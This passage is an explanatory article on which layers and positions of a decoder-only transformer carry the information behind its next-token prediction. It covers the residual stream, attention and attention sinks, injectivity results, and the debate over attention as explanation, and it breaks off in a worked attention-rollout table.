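# Which layers of a transformer carry the information that determines its next-token output

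## How does a transformer turn a prompt into a next-token prediction?

A decoder-only transformer is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Most large language models are decoder-only transformers, and they produce long answers by repeating this prediction. The network is a stack of layers with the same structure, and each layer revises a set of vectors, one for each piece of the text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how such networks compute their outputs, want to know which layers hold the information that determines the prediction.

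*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer as a system for machine translation, with an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder for the translation. Later language models kept roughly the decoder half, which is why they are called decoder-only models (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025).

### From text to vectors

Given the prompt "The capital of Italy is", a competent model continues with "Rome". A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary that typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a fragment of a few bytes. This example assumes that each word is one token, so "Italy" is at position 4 and "is" at position 5.

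Each token has a number, which is the index of its row in the embedding matrix, a learned table with one row for every vocabulary entry. That row is the token's embedding. Its length, usually written d, is the width of the model: 512 in the original transformer and 16,384 in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 layers. The embedding of "Italy" is the same in every sentence, so the model needs a separate way to represent word order. The simplest scheme adds a second learned vector that depends only on the token's position. Other models include relative position in the attention calculation at each layer.

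From here on, the model only updates these vectors. The state h(l,t) is the vector at position t after layer l. The starting vector is h(0,t), and in a model with L layers the final one is h(L,t). Northeastern's *Week 1*, a set of university course notes on interpretability, shows the whole computation as a grid of states, with a column for each token and a row for each layer. For the five-token prompt, the grid for Llama 3.1 405B has 5 columns and 127 rows, including one row for the embeddings.

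The last position is the final token of the prompt, here "is", and the model's prediction comes from that column of the grid. A source position is an earlier token whose content the prediction depends on. "Italy" is one, and so is "capital", since changing it to "currency" should also change the answer.

### What one layer does

A layer has two parts, an attention sublayer and a feed-forward sublayer. Attention brings in material from other positions. The feed-forward sublayer then transforms each position's vector by itself. In the arrangement that most current models use, known as pre-normalisation, layer l computes the following at position t:

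```
a(l,t) = Attention[l]( Norm h(l-1,1), ..., Norm h(l-1,t) )
u(l,t) = h(l-1,t) + a(l,t)
m(l,t) = FeedForward[l]( Norm u(l,t) )
h(l,t) = u(l,t) + m(l,t)
```

The attention sublayer takes the normalised states from the layer below, at position t and every position before it, and produces a(l,t), which the model adds to the old state at position t. The feed-forward sublayer takes the normalised sum and produces m(l,t), which the model adds to this sum. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) gives the same four equations with the layer index shifted by one, so the same layer can have different numbers in different papers.

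Norm stands for a rescaling that keeps the numbers in a workable range. Standard layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. Llama models use RMSNorm, a variant that omits the subtraction. Both methods normalise each position's vector separately, so neither moves information between positions. The 2017 transformer normalised after each sublayer. Jurafsky and Martin note that normalising before each sublayer turned out to work better, though this requires one extra normalisation after the last layer.

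The feed-forward sublayer first uses a matrix to map the state to a wider vector (2,048 entries against 512 in the original model). It then applies a non-linear function to each entry and uses a second matrix to map the result back to width d. Each entry of the wide vector is a neuron with its own fixed output vector. The sublayer's output is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by how strongly its neuron is active. The weights are the same at every position but differ from layer to layer.

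Notice where normalisation sits in the equations. It changes what a sublayer takes in, but it does not touch the running total. A layer therefore changes the state by exactly h(l,t) − h(l−1,t) = a(l,t) + m(l,t), which is how Csordás and colleagues define a layer's contribution. Adding up these differences from layer 1 to layer L, all the intermediate states cancel, and what remains is

```
h(L,t) = h(0,t) + [a(1,t) + m(1,t)] + ... + [a(L,t) + m(L,t)]
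```

The final state is the embedding plus all the sublayer outputs at that position. This running sum is called the residual stream. Both the term and this view of transformers come from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They describe the stream as the channel through which layers communicate, with no processing of its own. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) goes further, stating that it is the only such channel in a standard pre-normalisation transformer. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes a layer's new state as the old state plus the attention output plus the feed-forward output, omitting normalisation for brevity.

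The additive structure makes it ambiguous to say that a layer "carries" information, because the state after a layer can contain information that an earlier layer supplied. Elhage and colleagues point out that what a sublayer adds to the stream stays there unless a later sublayer cancels it by adding its negative. If the state after layer 60 contains the fact that the country is Italy, layer 5 may have supplied that fact and the next 55 layers may have passed it along. A state can also hold information about its own token and several others at once, because it has hundreds or thousands of dimensions and different sublayers can use different directions in it.

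### How attention moves information

An attention sublayer consists of many heads that work in parallel: 8 in the original transformer, 128 in Llama 3.1 405B. Each head multiplies the normalised state at every position by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. The query belongs to the position that receives information and the keys to the positions that might supply it. The values hold what the head would bring over. For a receiving position t and a supplying position j, with d_k the length of the queries and keys, the head computes:

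```
score(t,j)  = q(t) · k(j) / √d_k
weight(t,j) = softmax of the scores over all j ≤ t
output(t)   = [ sum over j ≤ t of weight(t,j) × v(j) ] × W_O
```

The dot product is large when query and key point in similar directions. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive weights that sum to one. One position attends to another when this weight is substantial. The matrix W_O maps the weighted average back to the width of the residual stream.

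*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example of attention small enough to check by hand. The context is the three tokens "refund", "order", "please", and the query at "please" has dot products of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.2 with their keys. Dividing these by √2 and applying softmax gives weights of about 31, 44 and 25 percent. The tokens' values are (0.1, 0.8), (0.9, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.4), so the weighted average is roughly (0.50, 0.44). The vector at "please" now contains information from all three tokens, with the largest weight on "order".

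The condition j ≤ t in the formulas is the causal mask. The model applies it by setting the score of every later position to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. Without the mask, training would not teach the model to predict the next token, because the model could simply look it up in the input. In the Italy prompt, the states at "The" depend only on "The", and the states at "Italy" depend on the first four tokens but not on "is". *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes that only the last position has access to the whole input.

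Textbooks usually describe the model as concatenating the heads' outputs and multiplying the result by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is the same as giving each head its own output matrix and adding the results, so each head contributes separately to the residual stream. They also distinguish two things a head does. Its queries and keys determine the attention pattern, which is how much it draws on each position. Its value and output matrices determine what it takes from those positions and in what form it adds that to the receiving position, so the attention pattern alone doesn't show what information the head moves.

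Attention is the only operation in the network that moves information between positions. Normalisation, the feed-forward sublayers and the unembedding all act on one position at a time. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has no layers, only an embedding and an unembedding. It can predict only from the current token, so the best it can do is learn which tokens tend to follow which. Given our prompt, it would predict what usually comes after "is", and it would make the same prediction for "The capital of France is". Adding feed-forward sublayers without attention would not change this. The information that makes the prediction differ between Italy and France must therefore reach the last position through attention, in one or more layers.

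Information from earlier tokens can reach the last position in more than one step. A head in layer 10 uses the states output by layer 9, and by then the state at "Italy" (position 4) may hold information from "capital". The last position could get information about both words from that state, get it from each word's own position, or reach the same result through more intermediate steps.

### From the last state to a token

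After the final layer, the model normalises h(L,T), where T is the last position, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one vector for every vocabulary token. Each token's score, or logit, is the dot product of its vector with the normalised state. Many models reuse the embedding matrix as the unembedding matrix, and others learn a separate one. Strictly, "unembedding" means only the matrix, but here it also includes the final normalisation.

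Softmax then converts logits to probabilities. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, four candidate tokens have logits of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, which give probabilities of about 64, 20, 14 and 2 percent. Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same number to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. The first two logits differ by 1.15, so the first token is about e^1.15, or 3.2, times as likely as the second. This is one reason researchers often measure the effect of an intervention by a logit difference, such as the logit of "Rome" minus that of "Paris".

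Because the final state is a sum, each logit is nearly a sum too. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write each logit as a sum of direct contributions, one from every attention head, one from every feed-forward sublayer and one from the embedding. Llama 3.1 405B has 16,255 such terms per logit. The split is exact only if the divisor in the final normalisation, which depends on the whole sum, is held fixed at its actual value. An early sublayer's output also changes the input to every later sublayer at that position, but its own term leaves out these indirect effects.

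After the network produces the probabilities, a separate decoding procedure chooses a token, either the most probable one or one sampled from the probabilities. It appends the token to the prompt, and the model runs again. The network itself is deterministic, so the same prompt always produces the same states and logits if the weights and numerical conditions are fixed.

### The two uses of a state

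During training, the model predicts the next token at every position at once, and each prediction counts towards the error that training reduces. The column at "Italy" must therefore end in a state from which the unembedding can predict what follows "The capital of Italy". The states below it contribute to that prediction, but training also shapes them to supply the keys and values that the column at "is" uses through attention.

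Something in the "Italy" column may matter a great deal for predicting "Rome" and hardly at all for predicting "is", or the reverse. In one experiment, Csordás and colleagues isolate what later tokens take from earlier ones by skipping a layer at all positions up to a chosen point and measuring the effect only at the positions after it.

The key-value cache, a standard method for speeding up generation, illustrates the second use. Suppose the decoder has selected "Rome" and appended it as position 6. The causal mask prevents columns 1 to 5 from depending on the new token, so their states do not change and the model needs to compute only the new column. In each layer, this requires a query at position 6 and the keys and values of all the earlier positions, which are stored in the cache from previous steps.

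The new column receives only the stored keys and values from the old ones, apart from the identity of the token the decoder chose. The model can discard the states of the "Italy" column once it has computed keys and values from them. It can also discard the logits at position 5, including the margin between "Rome" and the other tokens, once the decoder has chosen.

### The question and the evidence

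Finding the layers that determine the next token means establishing which layers and positions hold the relevant information, when it reaches the last position, and up to which layer interfering with it still changes the output. Ferrando and colleagues divide interpretability methods into those that locate the parts responsible for a prediction and those that decode what a state contains. Three kinds of evidence are useful here. Attention patterns show how much weight each position gives to the others. Vocabulary readouts such as the logit lens apply the unembedding to an intermediate state to show which tokens already score highly. Causal patching replaces a state with the corresponding one from another run, for instance on the prompt "The capital of France is", and measures how much the logits change. A readout can find information that the model never uses, so the course notes from Northeastern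 treat such a finding as an observation that still needs a causal test.

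## Which internal states can affect the next token?

A transformer's architecture limits which internal states can affect the next token, whatever the trained weights. By the equations for one layer, h(l,t), the state at layer l and position t, depends directly only on the states h(l−1,1) to h(l−1,t). A state can therefore affect the next token only if a path leads from it to the final-layer state at the last position, moving up one layer at a time and never to an earlier position.

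### A grid of fifteen states

For example, a four-layer model might receive the prompt "Rome is in", which should continue with "Italy". If each word is one token, the grid has three columns and five rows, including one for the embeddings, so it holds 15 states. The prediction comes from h(4,3). The table gives the number of routes from each state to h(4,3), where every step goes up one layer and either stays in its column or moves to a column further right.

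| | Position 1, "Rome" | Position 2, "is" | Position 3, "in" |
|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 (the state itself) |
| After layer 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After layer 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| After layer 1 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Embeddings | 10 | 4 | 1 |

The states h(4,1) and h(4,2) cannot affect the next token, because information could leave them only through the attention of a fifth layer, which the model doesn't have. They hold the model's predictions of what follows "Rome" and "Rome is", which the model discards when it generates text, as Eisner (2024) points out in *InAttention*. The other 13 states can all affect the next token. In general, a model with L layers and a prompt of T tokens has (L+1)T states, and all but T−1 of them can affect the next token. For the five-token prompt in Llama 3.1 405B, that is 631 states out of 635.

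The earlier positions' states after layer 3 can affect the current prediction only through the attention sublayer of layer 4, where position 3 uses their keys and values. Nothing else that layer 4 computes at the first two positions, including the output of its feed-forward sublayer, affects this prediction. By Eisner's count, the last layer therefore needs only T query-key pairs instead of (T²+T)/2, which is 3 instead of 6 here. States in lower layers have more routes. Information in h(2,1) can stay at its position until layer 4, or layer 3 can move it to "is" or directly to "in".

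Which states can affect the next token depends on how the layers are connected. Eisner trained models in which every layer takes its keys and values from the embeddings instead of from the layer below. With that design, only 7 of the 15 states would matter: the three embeddings and the four later states of the last column. These models, with 235 to 735 million parameters, predicted text slightly worse than ordinary models of about the same size. Ordinary models apparently benefit from the six intermediate states that cannot affect the next token in his design.

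The grid shows only which routes are possible. A route may still carry little or no information because a head gives a position almost no weight or because the head's value matrix discards the relevant part of the state. The architecture rules out so few states that finding the important ones depends almost entirely on experiments.

### Why a whole row always determines the output

Layers 3 and 4 have no input other than the three states after layer 2. The same holds at every depth below the top, so for each l from 0 to 3 there is a function G, made up of the remaining layers, such that

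```
h(4,3) = G[l]( h(l,1), h(l,2), h(l,3) )
```

A set of states like this is a complete cut, meaning that every route from the prompt to the output passes through it. If an experimenter runs the model on "Paris is in", copies all three states after layer 2, and pastes them into a run on "Rome is in", everything above layer 2 becomes identical to the Paris run, and so does the output. This would happen at any depth and with any weights, including random ones, so the experimenter can use it to check the code but learns nothing about the model from it.

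A complete cut need not lie in a single row. The first column depends only on itself, so h(2,1) fixes h(3,1), and the set h(2,1), h(3,2), h(3,3) also determines the output. A single state, however, is a complete cut only at the last position after the last layer. Pasting h(3,3) alone leaves the routes from h(3,1) and h(3,2) open, and layer 4 may still bring in "Rome" through them. (A prompt of one token is a trivial exception, since its grid has only one column.)

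The claim that "the last layer carries the answer" is therefore true of every decoder-only transformer, whatever it has learned, because the unembedding takes no other input. It is equally true that "the embeddings carry the answer", if that means all of them together. A claim about where the information sits is informative about a particular model only if it concerns part of a layer's states, such as the state at one position, and makes clear what "carry" means.

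### Five senses of carrying information

Let S be a state or set of states, and let Z be a property of the prompt, in this case the city it names. The phrase "S carries Z" can mean five different things.

The weakest claim is that Z is present in S, meaning that two prompts with different values of Z never produce the same S. Some function, however complicated, can then recover Z from S without error, and the mutual information between S and Z equals the entropy of Z.

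Z is decodable from S if a readout of some specified kind can recover it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives this an exact form. Let V be the family of permitted readouts, each of which turns a state into probabilities for the values of Z. Then

```
H_V(Z|S)   = lowest average of -log2 f(Z given S), over readouts f in V
H_V(Z)     = the same, when f receives an empty input
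I_V(S → Z) = H_V(Z) - H_V(Z|S)
```

The last quantity is the usable information in bits, and the further it is above zero, the more decodable Z is. Usable information equals the mutual information if V contains every possible function, but it can be much lower if V is a smaller family. The paper gives the example of an encrypted message about an opponent's plans, which has high mutual information with the plans but is useless to someone who can't decrypt it.

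As another example, suppose a state has two entries, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the city is Rome when their signs agree and Paris when they differ. The state determines the city completely, so it carries one bit of information about it. A linear readout takes a weighted sum of the entries, and no choice of weights does better than guessing, so the usable information for linear readouts is zero. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes more generally that a highly non-linear encoding can have high total and low usable information. If a feed-forward sublayer then computes the product of the two entries, a linear readout of the product can identify the city. The sublayer has made existing information easier to extract without creating any, which, as *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, is compatible with the rule that processing cannot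 add information.

A stronger claim is that the model uses Z in S. To test this, we run the model on a prompt x, replace S with its value on a counterfactual prompt x′ that differs only in Z, and let the later layers continue. If the output changes, the model uses Z in S. The state at the top of the "Rome" column, h(4,1), contains decodable information that the model does not use. Training shapes h(4,1) to predict what follows "Rome", and the distribution of words that follow "Paris" is different, so a readout can tell the two cities apart. But h(4,1) has no route to the current prediction. Experimenters have also found unused information in states that do have a route.

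Z in S is necessary if the model loses the correct answer when S no longer contains Z and nothing else has been tampered with. It is sufficient if replacing S alone with its value on x′ makes the model give the answer for x′. Suppose two states A and B both contain the city, and the logit of "Italy" minus the logit of "France" is

```
3a + 5b
```

where a and b are +1 for Rome, −1 for Paris and 0 if the state contains nothing about the city. For the original prompt the difference is 8. Swapping A to Paris lowers it to 2, so the model uses A. Removing the city from A leaves 5, and the answer is still "Italy", so A is not necessary. B isn't necessary either, since removing the city from it leaves 3. But swapping B gives −2 and the model answers "France", so B is sufficient. Only the two together are necessary.

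Two states can also both be necessary while neither is sufficient. Suppose the candidates are "Italy", "France" and "the". "The" has a fixed logit of 1.5, A and B each add 1 to the logit of the country they indicate, and all other contributions are zero. When both states encode Rome, "Italy" has a logit of 2 and the model outputs it. Removing the city from either state lowers "Italy" to 1, so the model outputs "the", which shows that both states are necessary. Replacing Rome with Paris in either state gives "Italy" and "France" 1 each, so the model still outputs "the", which shows that neither state is sufficient.

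Sufficiency implies use, as long as the two prompts have different answers. Use implies presence, because swapping two identical states changes nothing. But use does not imply decodability, because the model's later layers are nonlinear and may use information that a linear readout cannot find.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, tested models of 6 to 7 billion parameters. To test whether the content of earlier positions' states is necessary, they replaced all of those states at a chosen layer with random vectors of the same length. To test for sufficiency, they replaced the states of "Italy" with those of "France" in a question about Italy's capital. Swaps in the lower layers produced "Paris", while the answer was still "Rome" after swaps near the top. The first test is much less specific than the second, because a random vector removes both the country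 and the information that the prompt is a question about capitals. A wrong answer therefore doesn't show which of these the model needed.

### Why presence cannot single out a layer

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under conditions that standard training roughly meets, the function from a transformer's prompt to its final state at the last position is injective, meaning that no two different prompts produce the same state. This rules out looking for a layer at which information about the prompt first becomes present at the last position, or one at which it disappears.

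The conclusion holds with probability one over the choice of initial weights, under mild conditions. The vocabulary is finite and the prompt has a maximum length. Each layer has at least one attention head, and the states have at least four entries. Every component is real-analytic, which means that a power series describes it around each point. Softmax, common activation functions such as GELU, and layer normalisation with the usual small constant in its denominator all meet this condition. The initial weights come from a continuous distribution, so no exact setting has positive probability, and training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes below one.

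The proof starts with two fixed prompts and the squared distance between their last states, which is zero exactly when the states coincide. This distance is a real-analytic function of the weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of no volume, just as a curve has no area in the plane. A single setting of the weights for which the states differ rules out the first possibility. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, such a setting can be found by switching off all the layers and choosing embeddings that differ at the end. If they differ only earlier, the weights can be chosen so that one head in the first layer attends almost entirely to the first position where the prompts differ and copies a marker from it to the last position.

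Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of making these two prompts collide. Because the number of possible prompts is finite, the probability that any pair collides is also zero. Training cannot move the weights into the exceptional set either. A gradient step is itself a real-analytic map, and the paper proves that it cannot move a set of weights with positive volume into a set with zero volume.

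*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the analysis from the last layer to each layer separately. At a given layer, either some pair of prompts collides for every setting of the weights, or almost no setting produces any collision. The embedding row falls under the first case because h(0,3) is the vector for "in" whether the prompt begins with Rome or Paris. The second case applies from the first layer onward because the copying head in the proof is in that layer. In the small grid, h(1,3), h(2,3), h(3,3) and h(4,3) each identify the whole prompt.

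For almost all weights, h(1,3) alone determines the model's output in the sense that one could in principle work out the prompt from it and run the model again. But the model's remaining layers also use h(1,1) and h(1,2) to compute the output, so changing those can change the output even if h(1,3) stays the same.

Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-position states of 100,000 prompts from four datasets, about 5 billion pairs for each model, and found no collisions at any layer they examined. They counted two states as colliding if the distance between them was below one millionth. The smallest distance in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through the layers, and 0.620 after the last layer. They then appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts with the closest states and compared the results, more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again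 found no collisions.

Von Strauss found the same rise in distances in Llama 3 and Qwen models, but it came largely from the states getting longer. After he rescaled them by a typical length for each layer, the separation stayed roughly constant. The rising distances therefore don't by themselves show that information builds up with depth.

Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered prompts from states, using an algorithm called SipIt. It receives the states of all positions at one layer and works from left to right, trying tokens until the model produces a state that matches the observed one. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens in GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token, in 28 seconds on average. This is much easier than recovering the prompt from the last position's state alone, because each step has only one unknown token. Injectivity guarantees that only one prompt could have produced that last state,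 but it doesn't provide a practical way to find the prompt. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) calls a model invertible only if someone can find the inverse in practice.

The theorem also applies to real numbers, but computers round them. Von Strauss found no collisions when he rounded the states to 8 bits per entry, but a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. His proof doesn't cover ReLU activations, clipping or low-precision training. Exact injectivity fails for long prompts because there are more possible prompts than states. A state with 16,384 entries of 16 bits has at most 2^262,144 possible values, and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more prompts than that once prompts exceed about 15,500 tokens. Nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, so this hardly matters for ordinary text.

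The mutual information between the last position's state and any property of the prompt is therefore the same after layer 1 as after layer 126. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) reached a similar conclusion about two earlier language models, BERT and ELMo. It argued that, under a mild assumption, their representations contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself. On this ground, the paper questioned whether probing, which means training a classifier to predict a property from a state, was well-founded.

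How well information can be decoded from a state varies with depth, but the measured pattern depends on the readout and on what counts as new information. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) measured how much information about properties such as part of speech can be decoded from a state beyond what the word's plain embedding provides. By this measure, the properties were accessible at deeper layers than earlier probing had suggested.

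Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that missing information does not explain a probe's failure, and that injectivity gives causal and probing analyses a sound foundation. The first claim follows from the theorem under its idealised assumptions. The second is too strong, because the theorem applies equally to an untrained network with random weights, which preserves the whole prompt in its last state but makes no sensible use of it.

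*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines a common test of whether a network implements a given algorithm. Researchers learn a map between the network's states and the algorithm's variables, change a variable through the map, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The paper proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any network can pass this test for any algorithm, under assumptions that include injectivity. In its experiments, complex maps scored 100 percent on language models with random weights, even though those models cannot do the task, which was to complete sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. Restricting the maps to linear ones removes the problem, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and the paper cites several studies that found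 exceptions.

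## What do attention patterns show?

Attention patterns require the least extra computation of the three kinds of evidence, because the model already computes the weights when it runs. Suppose a head in layer 40, at the last position of "The capital of Italy is", gives "Italy" a weight of 0.6. That weight only scales the value vector from position 4, where "Italy" is. How much this changes the last position's state depends on the length of that vector, and whether it brings over anything about Italy depends on what the state at position 4 contains by layer 40. The weight alone therefore doesn't show that the model fetches the country in that layer.

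### Weight and contribution

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rewrite a head's output so that each position's share is visible. Because the output matrix W_O acts linearly, it can be applied to each value vector before the sum:

```
f(j)            = v(j) × W_O
output(t)       = sum over j of weight(t,j) × f(j)
contribution(j) = weight(t,j) × length of f(j)
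```

Suppose a head at the last position gives the first token a weight of 0.9 and "Italy" a weight of 0.1. If the first token's vector f has length 0.1 and that of "Italy" has length 5, the first token contributes a vector of length 0.09 and "Italy" one of length 0.5. "Italy" contributes more than five times as much as the first token, even though it has a ninth of the weight.

Kobayashi and colleagues measured both factors in BERT-base, a 12-layer encoder without a causal mask, on 992 sequences from Wikipedia. Within a head, the length of f typically varied by about 22 percent around its average, so the weight was a fair guide for most words. But heads gave very large weights to the separator token that BERT receives after each passage, and the larger the weight, the shorter f tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.69 (on a scale from −1 to 1). For ordinary words the correlation was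 −0.06. The model also took less from common words than from rare ones, almost entirely through the length of f, which an attention map does not show.

Multiplying each attention weight by the length of the vector it scales fixes the most obvious problem with raw weights, but others remain. Two heads can add long vectors that cancel each other, and a long vector can point in a direction that doesn't affect the logits being studied.

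### Attention sinks

In decoder-only models, the token with large weights and little content is usually the first one. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found this while trying to run models on endless text with a fixed amount of memory, as described in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. When they cached only the keys and values of the latest 1,024 tokens, Llama 2 13B had a perplexity of 5,158 on a 65,000-token book. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction error per token. A value of 5 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.) Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 reduced the perplexity to 5.40. With line breaks in place of the original first four tokens, it was 5.60, so the model needed tokens at those positions, but their content made little difference.

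Xiao and colleagues named such tokens attention sinks. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, point out that several papers had described the same behaviour in 2019 under names such as "null attention" and "no-op". Xiao and colleagues' explanation is that the softmax function makes a head's weights sum to one, so the weight must go somewhere even when no token is relevant, and the initial tokens are available to every later position.

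This also explains why removing a token that contributes almost nothing can ruin the output. In the example above, deleting the first token would raise the weight on "Italy" from 0.1 to 1, and the contribution of "Italy" from 0.5 to 5. When a position's contribution is small, its content matters little to that head, but the head may still not work normally without the position.

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), Gu, Pang and colleagues counted a head as having a sink if its average weight on the first token exceeded 0.3. In Llama 3 8B, 99 percent of heads met this condition on natural text and 91 percent on random tokens. None met it when the input was a single token repeated, because all positions then have identical states and share the weight. On ordinary inputs, the first token's key and value vectors are both short, but the key gets a high score because it points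 in nearly the same direction as the other positions' queries. Gu and colleagues then trained models of up to 1 billion parameters with sigmoid attention, in which the weights need not sum to one. No sinks appeared, which is good evidence that sinks arise because softmax forces the weights to sum to one.

Barbero and colleagues argue that attention heads are often idle because this protects a deep network from over-mixing. Each attention sublayer averages information across positions, and after many rounds of averaging the states would become too similar to be useful. A head that puts nearly all its weight on a token with a short value vector leaves the state almost unchanged. One first-layer head in Gemma 7B is active in some contexts and idle in others. It attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-sequence token, whose value vector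 is the shortest.

If this account is right, deeper models and models trained on longer texts should have stronger sinks. Barbero and colleagues found both. With a stricter threshold of 0.8, 46 percent of heads had a sink in Llama 3.1 8B, 73 percent in the 70B model and 78 percent in the 405B model. In models of about 120 million parameters that they trained themselves, sinks were almost absent at a training length of 128 tokens and became common at longer ones. The Llama comparison is weaker evidence than the training-length comparison because the Llama models also differ in width and number of heads.

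Their most direct test is harder to interpret. They changed one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B, for instance "greatest" to "best", and the change spread much further through the other positions' states when the beginning-of-sequence token was missing. But that token was always present in training, so deleting it may have impaired the model as well as removing the sink, and some of the extra spread may come from that impairment. In one of their own small models, trained with the token fixed in first place, deleting it raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

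Because of sinks, a large attention weight does not always mean that a head is reading information specific to the prompt. Most heads in the largest Llama 3.1 model give most of their weight to the fixed beginning-of-sequence token that starts each prompt. The causal mask prevents this token's states from depending on anything that follows, so they are the same for every prompt and cannot help distinguish Italy from France.

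### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, examined whether attention weights explain the predictions of recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and update a state as they go. Their networks read in both directions, and a single attention layer then took a weighted average of the states to produce a prediction, such as whether a film review was positive. They reasoned that if the weights explain the prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

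To test the first condition, they compared the ranking of words by attention with the ranking by gradient, which measures how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in a word's input. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. In the recurrent network, the average correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets and classes, compared with 0.48 to 0.84 in a simpler network that processed each word separately before averaging. The attention layer did much the same in both, so the lower correlations are probably due to the recurrent part, which spreads information from every word over all the states before attention is applied.

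For the second condition, they shuffled each text's weights 100 times. Many predictions barely changed, even when one word had held most of the weight. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering), and often found weights that barely overlapped with the originals. In one negative review, the model had attended to "waste", but weights concentrated on "was" gave the same prediction.

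Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but not their search for alternative attention weights. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text while holding the rest of the network fixed, so a trained attention layer might never produce the alternatives they found. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that many weightings will unsurprisingly give the same answer when the input is a 179-word review and the output is a single number. They then replaced the learned weights with equal ones. On two of the news datasets, the F1 score hardly fell (from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of them). Those datasets therefore can't test whether attention explains the model's output, because the model did not need learned attention weights there.

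They then trained a complete second model to match the first one's predictions while attending differently. This was possible on all four remaining datasets, though the weights differed less than those that Jain and Wallace had found. To see whether the new weights were as good as the old, Wiegreffe and Pinter imposed them on a simple network that treats each word in isolation. On film reviews it scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, 0.905 with those of the original model and 0.700 with those of the second model. The original weights evidently reflect which words matter for the task. (On one of two medical datasets the two sets of weights did equally well.)

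The two papers differ less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one, which describes how the model reached its output. They conclude that attention can provide a plausible explanation, and that the alternatives they found are a reason for caution about treating it as the one faithful explanation. Finding the positions that determine an output requires a faithful explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter use a simple network to show that the weights pick out useful words, but a particular prediction may not have depended on those words.

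Alternative weights are also easier to find for some tasks than for others. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to extend the trained-adversary method to question answering and to judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the method did not produce different attention on those tasks. A next-token prediction is a distribution over the whole vocabulary, so it is probably harder to reproduce with arbitrary weights than a single yes-or-no score.

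The 2019 numbers are therefore weak evidence about current transformers. In one respect, attention is better evidence in a transformer than in a recurrent network, because information about a word can leave its position only through attention, whereas in a recurrent network it can reach the output without any attention to that position. Consistently tiny contributions along every route from "Italy" to the last position would therefore be real evidence that the country has little influence. But transformers also mix information before attention acts, and they repeat that mixing in every layer.

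### Mixed states and attention rollout

Above the first layer, a weight points to a state that already mixes several tokens, so a head that attends to "is" may be collecting information about "Rome". Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input tokens. It has three steps:

1. Average the attention weights over all heads in a layer, which gives a matrix W with a row for each receiving position.
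2. Account for the residual stream, in which each state also keeps its old content, by taking half of W and half of the identity matrix I.
3. Multiply these matrices from the top layer down to the first.

```
A(l)       = 0.5 × W(l) + 0.5 × I
Rollout(l) = A(l) × A(l-1) × ... × A(1)
```

This example uses the prompt "Rome is in" and two layers, with invented weights. The table lists the weights after the second step, in the order "Rome", "is", "in".

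| Receiving position | Averaged weights W | Adjusted weights A |
|---|---|---|
| "is" in layer 1 | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.4, 0.6, 0 |
| "in" in layer 1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.9 |
| "in" in layer 2 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.05, 0.35, 0.6 |

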